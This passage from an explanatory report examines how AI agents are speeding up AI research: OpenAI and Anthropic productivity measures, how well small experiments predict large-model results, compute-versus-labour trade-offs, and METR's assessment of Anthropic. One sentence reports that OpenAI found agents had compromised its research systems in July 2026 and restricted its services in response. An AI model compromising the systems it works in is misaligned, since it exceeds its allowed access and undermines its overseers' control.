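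Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, one closer to low-level engineering. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

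Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how slow the starting code is. Code that runs at 1% of a chip's maximum speed has room for a 52-fold improvement, while a large training run at 40% can get at most 2.5 times faster by using the chip better. The comparison with a skilled person is more informative, since both worked on the same task. It shows that Claude is very good at optimisation when somebody else has set the goal and a program can check the answer. Choosing what to do next in an open-ended investigation is a different skill, which Anthropic tested separately.

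Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, also report rapid improvement, based on tests of publicly available models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They add that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Agents can also diagnose faults in large systems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. This is one incident that the company chose to publish, but faults like this can delay a lot of research at once.

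At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those questions had gone. These declines are better evidence than the amount of code, because they reflect problems researchers needed to solve.

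OpenAI's measures of agent activity have grown quickly.

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday (August 2026) | 5.7 per researcher per day (November report) |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Unaided success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

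An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, added up across agents that may run in parallel. It doesn't mean three extra days of human work. The later figure of 5.7 comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which also reports that some researchers complained of "AI slop". An agent that runs all night raises the count by the same amount whether its solution is good or bad.

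The success rates are more useful, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they stopped handing over tasks the agents were likely to fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention.

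It is harder to tell how much this engineering has raised the number of experiments. OpenAI's larger supply of chips may explain part of the August record, and researchers could also have run more experiments by making each one smaller. The number of experiments of a given size per chip would be a better measure of engineering, because a rise would show that researchers were getting more done with the same hardware.

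OpenAI's response to a security incident gives a rough idea of what happens when infrastructure limits research. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, the company temporarily shut down the service that runs isolated computing environments for training. It brought the service back with more restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Part of the fall was deliberate, because OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Still, researchers had the same chips and presumably as many ideas, but they couldn't use them until the engineering was in place.

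In August, new rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, and the chips going to those models fell by a further 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models, so researchers evidently had other work ready for them. Once the infrastructure was running again, OpenAI looked much more like Douglas's description of Gemini, with more experiments than it had chips to run.

### The parts that are still hard

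Agents succeed far more often at some kinds of engineering than at others. OpenAI estimates in its November report, *The jagged frontier*, that from August to mid-October 2026 agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Serving code may be harder because it has to be both fast and correct, on systems that many other people are changing. A fault may appear only under heavy traffic, or make the answers slightly worse without causing an error. In Anthropic's optimisation test, by contrast, an agent can find out quickly whether each change worked. The two OpenAI figures may also cover tasks of different lengths, so they don't prove that serving is three times as hard.

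Delegating a task to an agent can save time even if the agent succeeds only 25% of the time. Suppose the task takes a person *T* hours, checking the agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person does the task whenever the agent fails, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which is less than *T* if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For a four-hour task at a 25% success rate, delegating saves time if checking takes less than an hour. At 79%, checking can take up to about three hours. This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure, which is hardest to guarantee for faults that appear only when the system is busy.

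Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck now that there is so much more code to review. It also has Claude review every proposed change. Looking back at past incidents on its chatbot's website, the company estimated that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, leaving the rest for people or other tests to find.

Claude now takes on whole tasks as well as pieces of code. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes tracking how much of its research and development AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested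 a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. (A later section examines how much faster such help makes the company overall, including the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

Researchers' preferences suggest that engineering still matters a great deal. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Losing 30% of its computing power would reduce a team's usable computing power as much as a fall in utilisation from 45% to about 32%. That trade makes sense only if the tools speed up work that was holding the team back. The question was hypothetical, and people may overvalue tools they have got used to. But the median researcher was willing to lose a larger share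 of their colleagues than of their chips, which fits Douglas's view that chips were scarcer than people.

Engineering is still a limit, but a narrower one. Agents have made writing and troubleshooting ordinary experiment code much less work, and a team like Bricken's in 2024 would now find its experiments far easier to build. Low-level work on large, shared systems is still difficult, and it is more valuable now that experiment code is easy to write. If a team's agents have 50 experiments ready and its chips can run only 20, writing more experiments faster doesn't help, but raising chip utilisation from 30% to 45% lets the team run ten more.

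## Do small experiments show what will work at full scale?

Short experiment cycles help only if results from small models also hold for large ones. Douglas told Patel that a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. This was one of his reasons for training big models even when chips for experiments were scarce. Large models have properties that small ones lack, and a team finds out about them only by training a large model.

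### Forecasting one model and choosing between two

Douglas's example of a trend that held was GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model describes fitting a scaling law to smaller models trained by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after the main training run began, the company used this law to forecast GPT-4's final loss, and the result was very close to the forecast. Some abilities were harder to forecast. At judging whether a past bet had been wise, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a similar success, in which researchers forecast the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the computing power.

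Each of these forecasts was for a single recipe. A researcher with a new idea has to choose between two recipes, and the difference between them may be smaller than the error in the forecasts. If each forecast is typically off by 1%, the errors are independent, and the new recipe is 0.5% better, the forecasts will rank the two recipes wrongly 36% of the time. A direct comparison can be more reliable because errors that affect both recipes equally cancel out. Even so, an accurate forecast of one model's loss is weak evidence that small runs identify the right changes.

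### Most changes don't survive a fair test

Many published improvements disappear when tested in a new code base, before anyone tries them on a larger model. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues asked why most people still used something close to the original Transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all large language models. They put more than 40 published modifications into one code base and trained each with the same recipe, in models with about 220 million parameters. Only about five improved the model meaningfully. The gains reported for the rest may have depended on details of the original code or tasks.

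In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 different modifications. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and scored them on 12 sets of test questions. Six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and the other seven were too close to the baseline to tell.

The researchers had to measure run-to-run noise to decide what counted as too close. A training run starts from random parameters and usually processes its data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, so runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce slightly different models. The three baseline runs at Tencent scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of about 0.21 percentage points. Anyone who ran the baseline once and a modification once could easily mistake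 a chance difference of 0.3 points for an improvement.

If one run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of *n* runs each has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many runs. At Tencent's noise level, a modification that really adds 0.3 points would score below the baseline 15% of the time with one run each and 4% of the time with three.

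Testing more ideas makes it more likely that a useless one will look good by luck. If all 19 modifications were useless, and the researchers accepted any result that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time, they would have a 62% chance of accepting at least one. They therefore divided the 5% threshold by 19, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction. Only two of the six apparent improvements met this stricter threshold. The correction is strict enough that some of the other four may also be real.

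Repeating a run with new seeds can expose a lucky result, but it can't show whether a real gain will last in a larger model. The Tencent researchers therefore retested 12 of the modifications in models with 3 billion parameters. Seven that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion still did, and two that had clearly failed still failed. Training became unstable with the other three and never finished. These included HybridNorm, one of the two modifications that had passed the strict test. It broke down at about the same point in training with all three seeds, which the researchers attributed to a known problem with its type of normalisation in models with many layers.

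Results from the smaller models were also a poor guide to which modification would help most. The modification that came first at 1.2 billion parameters was sixth of the seven at 3 billion, and the one that came first at 3 billion had earlier been too close to the baseline to tell whether it helped. The researchers ran the larger baseline only once, so a bad seed could have made all seven modifications look better than they were. But the smallest of the seven gains was more than four times the noise in the smaller baseline, so a bad seed probably doesn't fully explain the gains.

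### Choosing training data

Choosing data is one of the most common uses of small experiments. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They stopped most of the repeat runs early. The recipes differed in their sources and in how strictly they filtered the text or removed duplicates.

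The researchers took the ranking of the recipes at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds, as the right answer. They then checked how often smaller models picked the better recipe across the 300 possible pairs. Models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the computing power of the largest models. They got about 60 pairs wrong, though picking the worse of two nearly equal recipes does little harm.

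Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting scaling laws to results from several model sizes, and none led to better choices than ranking the recipes at one size with the same computing power. Curve fitting should have an advantage in principle, because it can show that one recipe will overtake another at a larger size, and the curves did cross often. Errors in the fitted curves probably offset this advantage.

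Changing how they scored the small models helped more. Small models get most hard questions wrong, so their percentage scores give little information about the data. Measuring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer detects improvements before the model starts answering correctly. With this kind of measure, runs that used 0.01% of the computing power predicted more than 80% of decisions on several benchmarks, including two of programming problems. It did not help with two sets of mathematics problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a later refinement that weights tokens according to the probabilities an expert model assigns them.

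Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point out another difficulty. Data teams usually train every small model with the same settings, but the people who train the large model then tune its settings to the chosen data. When the researchers compared a well-known dataset with a version with more duplicates removed, the original was better at one learning rate and the new version was better at a slightly higher one.

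They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. With learning rate η, the loss on the test text falls by about

η*a* − η²*b*/2,

where *a* measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction that the test text calls for, and *b* measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose one dataset has *a* = 1 and *b* = 8, and another has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first dataset reduces the loss slightly more (0.0096 against 0.0088). At 0.1 the second does (0.07 against 0.06).

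At a very low learning rate, only *a* matters much. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate far below the usual one, which makes the models worse but improves the comparison between datasets. With this change, the rankings of 23 datasets from models with 125 million parameters had a correlation above 0.95 with those from carefully tuned models with 1 billion.

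Some choices about data depend on model size. A team with little text on a subject can train on it repeatedly, but has to decide how many times. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 repetitions of text derived from Wikipedia than after 24. The result reversed in models about twice as large, with 80 million parameters, where the loss was lower after 24 repetitions by a substantial 0.139.

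### Settings that have to change with size

A good idea can also seem to stop working because nobody has adjusted the settings for a larger model. Two groups reached opposite conclusions about new update rules for this reason.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten update rules with AdamW, the usual choice, in models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Each rule's speedup is the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the new rule needed. Earlier papers often claimed twofold speedups, but many compared the new rule with a badly tuned baseline. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

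With careful tuning, the best speedup was 1.4 times in the smallest models, falling to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. An extrapolation suggested that Muon, the update rule that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of different update rules could cross as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so the rule that was ahead halfway through could finish behind.

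Three months later, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the speedup of Muon and two similar optimizers stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then used formulas to adjust its settings for the larger ones. When they left the settings unchanged, the speedup quickly disappeared as the models grew.

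Their formulas extend a method called muP, short for maximal update parametrisation. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that researchers could use it to tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one without tuning again. The idea is to make each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is. Each output is a weighted sum of *d* inputs:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d *x*_d

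At each step, AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up, and the layer's output changes in proportion to the learning rate times the layer's width. If the layer becomes 16 times as wide at the same learning rate, each step changes the output about 16 times as much, which can make training unstable. muP avoids this by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. A learning rate of 0.004 that works at a width of 256 becomes 0.00025 at a width of 4,096.

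The starting weights need a different adjustment because they are random. Their effects partly cancel, so the sum grows only with √*d*, and scaling the weights by 1/√*d* keeps the output the same size.

Muon needs a different formula. It treats each matrix of weights as a whole and limits how strongly an update can change the layer's output, so the learning rate for most layers can stay the same as the model widens. A team that used AdamW's formula would give its larger models too low a learning rate and might conclude that Muon doesn't scale. Qiu and colleagues tried this, reducing both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every step) in proportion to width. At 1.4 billion parameters, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times. It kept the full speedup only when each layer's learning rate followed Muon's own formula and the weight decay shrank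 with width.

This doesn't prove that the earlier result was wrong. Wen and colleagues had also adjusted their settings, by fitting curves to the best settings at smaller sizes. They checked the curves with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW, but Muon's settings could still have been slightly off. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a small error in loss can greatly change the estimated speedup. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, a figure that Qiu and colleagues cite, raising Muon's loss by 1.2% would reduce a speedup of 1.4 to 1.1. Kimi K2's developers had trained that trillion-parameter model with a version of Muon before either study came out, so the rule works at that size, but this doesn't show how much computing power it saved.

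muP has limits too. It didn't work well for some update rules without further corrections, and Qiu and colleagues advise checking the learning rate again if the width changes by more than a factor of ten. It also carries over only the settings, so an idea can have the right learning rate in a large model and still not help.

Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many randomly chosen combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Reaching a 73% chance with the smaller model takes 16 tries.

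This may explain why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in models this small. Lourie and colleagues saw no clear scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations per size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Trying that many is practical because the models are tiny. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

The researchers then applied the method to an old question about the Transformer: whether to put normalisation before or after each block of calculations. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on putting it before. Experiments on models with at most 134 million parameters gave the same answer, using as much computing power as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The result is encouraging, although they already knew which answer to expect.

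The method relies on models having the same abilities when they have the same loss and were trained on the same data. That was true in the normalisation experiments, but the Tencent results include exceptions. One replacement for softmax in the attention calculation raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. A researcher who changes how attention works therefore needs to test the model's abilities as well as its loss.

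### Gains that grow with size

Small tests can also make a major advance look unimportant. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements from a small Transformer. Most individual changes made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9.

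They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. Reaching a fairly high loss took an LSTM 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer, and reaching a lower one took 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers had made training 352 times more efficient. Using the Chinchilla rule to balance model size and data better contributed another factor of 3.7. But removing several later improvements to the Transformer barely changed how fast its loss fell with scale, so small experiments can measure those improvements reasonably well.

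A new design's advantage grows with computing power when its scaling law is steeper than the old design's. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^−*a* for the old design and *C*^−*b* for the new one, where *C* is computing power. The new design's efficiency gain is then proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). If *b* is 1.3 times *a*, the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. A researcher who tested the new design at only one small size, and found it 0.8 times as efficient as the old one, would have dropped it, even though it would be about 13 times as efficient with 10,000 times the computing power.

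Comparing slopes could prevent this mistake, but slopes are hard to measure. Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each way of placing normalisation, and the one that did worse at the sizes they tested seemed likely to win eventually. But the better one stayed ahead when they assumed that both would approach the same lowest possible loss. They couldn't tell from their data which assumption was right, so they put more trust in the comparison at the sizes they had tested.

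The estimate of 352 has the same weakness, since it extrapolates from very small models to the scale of 2023 models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to the measured slopes and that better settings might have helped the LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in slope in historical data and found them negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past advances also favoured large models because researchers were developing methods for the larger models they planned to train. Methods that help small models just as much may exist, but researchers had less reason to look for them.

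### How many bad ideas get through

A small test can be wrong fairly often and still be useful for deciding what to test next. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would help at full scale, and a small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Then 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones pass. About 31% of the ideas that pass are good, compared with 10% of the original 100. Most that pass are still bad because there were so many more bad ideas to begin with.

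If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 6.4 good ideas and 3.6 bad ones pass both, so 64% are good. Each such test multiplies the odds that an idea is good by four (0.8/0.2), from 1 to 9 at the start to 4 to 9 after one test and 16 to 9 after two. If only 2% of ideas are good, as in Shazeer's quip, 25% of those that pass two tests are good, and 57% of those that pass three.

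The small test also saves a lot of computing power. Suppose the second test uses a larger model and needs 50 times as much computing power as the first. Running both stages then uses as much as 1,400 small tests, compared with 5,000 for running the larger test on all 100 ideas. The two stages find 6.4 good ideas instead of 8, but use about a third as much computing power per good idea.

These benefits depend on the two tests producing different errors. Suppose nine of the 18 bad ideas that passed the first test help small models but not large ones. Those nine will pass every accurate test on a small model, however many seeds the researcher uses. If the other nine passed by luck, only about one of them will pass again.

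| Tests | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small test | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Two small tests, where half the bad ideas that pass really help small models | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| Two small tests that make exactly the same mistakes | 8 | 18 | 31% |

In the third case, another small test would remove more good ideas and hardly any bad ones, so the share of good ideas among those left would fall slightly, to 36%. The researcher needs a test that changes whatever caused the mistake, for example by using a larger model, more data or settings tuned separately for each idea.

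### What a small test can settle

How much a researcher can learn from a small model depends on the kind of change.

| Change | What small models can show | What needs a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A minor change to one component | Usually whether it helps, given several seeds | Which of several good changes is best, and whether training stays stable |
| A new update rule | Whether it beats a well-tuned baseline | Whether the speedup lasts with properly scaled settings |
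| A different source or filter for data | Large differences in quality | Close choices |
| The number of times to repeat data | The best number for that size | The best number for a larger model |
| A new basic design | Whether it trains, with a rough idea of the slope | How large the gain will be |
| An ability that small models lack | Very little | Almost everything |

These judgements come from pre-training experiments on models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. They may not hold for reinforcement learning, where the scaling laws are less clear. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* also notes that checking whether small runs are reliable requires training a larger model for comparison.

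That gives companies another reason to keep training big models, because every large run lets a team check its earlier forecasts.

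## How much would more computing power or more researchers speed progress?

Training a large model to check results from small ones uses chips that could have run thousands of small tests. Companies rarely have enough chips for both, and many researchers think this shortage limits progress more than anything else.

### The argument for computing power

Douglas told Patel that he expected AI to speed up his own work a great deal, but that faster progress in methods would also need more computing power. He compared AI research to biology, where a researcher with a good hypothesis still has to grow the cells and wait. Testing a new update rule takes the same amount of computation however quickly someone writes the code.

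The growth of frontier models adds to the shortage. Patel asked whether having to train ever larger models would slow down an AI that was trying to improve itself, and Douglas agreed that it would. Suppose a company tests its ideas using 1% of the computing power of its next main training run. If that run needs ten times as much computing power as the last one, each test does too. If the company's computing power for experiments has grown only fourfold, it can run only 40% as many tests.

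Companies' spending fits this view. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $2 billion to serve users and $5 billion for research and training. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, and most of the rest went to experiments and models it never released. Patel had asked Douglas whether a company short of computing power for experiments should give them a larger share, but at OpenAI the share was evidently large already. The estimate shows that OpenAI's managers valued experiments highly, but not how much faster research would have gone with twice as many experiments.

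Patel also pointed out that a shortage of chips is in one way an easier problem than a shortage of taste, because a company can fix it with money.

### What Douglas's guess implies

Patel called Douglas's guess, that ten times the chips would make the Gemini programme about five times faster, an elasticity of 0.5, presumably because five is half of ten. Elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by one percent, and for a change as large as tenfold the calculation needs logarithms. If the speed of progress is proportional to *C*^*ε*, where *C* is experiment compute and *ε* is a constant elasticity, then

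5 = 10^*ε*, so *ε* = log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.7.

| Elasticity | Speed with twice the chips | Speed with ten times the chips | Chips needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5 times | 2.7 times as many |

The AI Futures Project's power of 0.65, an upper limit on what extra chips can do in its model, is close to this.

Douglas's guess is also consistent with an elasticity that falls as chips are added. A programme with a queue of good experiments might speed up by a factor of 1.9 from the first doubling of its chips, 1.7 from the second, 1.4 from the third and 1.1 from the final increase to ten times the original number. Together, these gains would also make it about five times as fast. The next few chips would then speed progress more than an elasticity of 0.7 suggests, and later ones less, since the team would have run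 its best experiments and its researchers would struggle to interpret all the results. Douglas was also guessing on the spot, about one programme, in early 2024. Agents have since made experiments much easier to prepare, so extra chips probably speed progress more now than they did then.

### Can labour replace chips?

Douglas's guess is about adding chips while the people stay the same. A company with powerful agents has the opposite question, because its labour can grow much faster than its supply of chips. Economists often use this formula, called a production function, when two inputs can partly replace each other:

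*Y* = [*aC*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

*Y* is the amount of useful research per year, *C* is experiment compute, and *L* is the combined labour of people and agents. All three start at 1. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), which measures how far a company shifts its mix of chips and labour when one becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other. The elasticity in Douglas's guess is a different quantity.

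Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that agents increase labour tenfold while the number of chips stays the same. If *r* is −1, output is 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.8. The formula would divide by zero at *r* = 0, but as *r* approaches 0, output approaches *C*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*), which is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. If *r* is 0.5, output is about 4.3.

| *r* | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 900 times the labour | Gain from doubling the chips after a tenfold rise in labour |
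|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 240 | 21% |

A laboratory in the top row cannot double its output by adding labour alone, even with unlimited agents. Once it has good agents, it should spend nearly all its extra money on chips. At *r* = 0, adding labour can raise output without limit, and every tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 3.2. At *r* = 0.5, a laboratory with capable agents and few chips could keep up with a much richer rival.

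Labour can replace chips in several ways. An engineer working on low-level code can raise utilisation to get more arithmetic out of the same hardware, and a researcher with better taste wastes fewer runs. Researchers can also stop hopeless runs earlier, or look again at old results before running new experiments. These methods all have limits, though. *r* may fall as labour grows, because once the first agents have fixed the obvious waste, there may be none left for later ones to fix.

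We can't tell from Douglas's guess which row is right. It fits *r* = −1 if the weight on compute is 0.89, *r* = 0 if it is 0.70, and *r* = 0.5 if it is 0.57. Ten times the labour would then speed up research by a factor of 1.1, 2.0 or 3.7, respectively. Someone who accepts his figure could therefore still believe either that agents will barely speed up research or that they will speed it up greatly.

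### What researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked its five interviewees how much faster progress would be with more labour. They had to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. The interviewees first considered a project of their own that had taken at least a month, and then the field as a whole.

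Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. They still thought progress might go 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very uncertain. If *a* is 0.5, a factor of 2 corresponds to *r* = −1, and a factor of 20 to an *r* of about −0.07. So even in the most optimistic answer, labour replaces chips slightly less easily than in the middle row of the table. The conversion is rough, because some interviewees may also have allowed for good ideas becoming harder to find.

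They disagreed mostly about how much waste there was to remove. One thought that researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better planning might find more of them. They also disagreed about management. Some thought companies already used their chips close to optimally, while one thought that large companies lose a lot through poor communication and work of doubtful value.

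The interviewees expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code costs more than running it. One warned that small experiments would miss some advances. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Other work, such as finding better prompts or building software that lets a model use tools, needs few chips at any size. A company with plenty of labour and few chips could do more of this work.

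In Owen's interviews from the same year, three of the eight participants raised computing power as an obstacle to automating research. They were partly concerned that agents need chips, which a company might prefer to use for experiments. Under the formula, if running the agents takes a fifth of a company's experiment compute, the gain from ten times the labour falls from 1.8 to 1.5 at *r* = −1 and from 3.2 to 2.8 at *r* = 0, so the agents are still worth having in both cases.

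The interviews are more useful for identifying mechanisms than for estimating numbers. Only thirteen people answered these questions, and none of them had yet worked with agents as capable as those of 2026. One of Owen's participants called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% over five years an extremely optimistic limit.

### One set of data, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from figures on researchers, salaries and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' time. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher; if they can't, that ratio should have changed less than relative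 prices did.

When Whitfill and Wu simply counted computing power, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6 (an *r* of about 0.6), which would mean that labour can replace chips quite easily. They then counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could run. This gave an elasticity close to zero, in which case extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips.

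The same history can support both results, as an example with invented numbers shows. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries and companies respond by using 400 times as much of it per researcher, the elasticity is log 400 / log 10, or 2.6. But if training a frontier model also takes 400 times as much computing power as before, each researcher can still run only the same number of experiments at that size. Each such experiment costs 40 times as much relative to salaries, but the number per researcher hasn't changed, so the elasticity is zero.

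Which of the two measures is better depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Computing power is the better measure for research on minor changes, while the number of near-frontier experiments is better for research on new basic designs and on abilities that only large models have. A company does both kinds of research, so its true elasticity is probably between the values the two measures give and changes with the work it is doing.

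The data also cover only four companies, and outsiders had to estimate many of the figures. The method assumes that each company chose the best mix of chips and people at current prices, so the estimate would be off if a company couldn't get chips at the listed price or hired ahead of an expected boom.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By 2026, agents had increased the supply of labour so much that outsiders could look directly for its effect on progress. Anthropic invited METR to do this, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is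 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access unprecedented. The access included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

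*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

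The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

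Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

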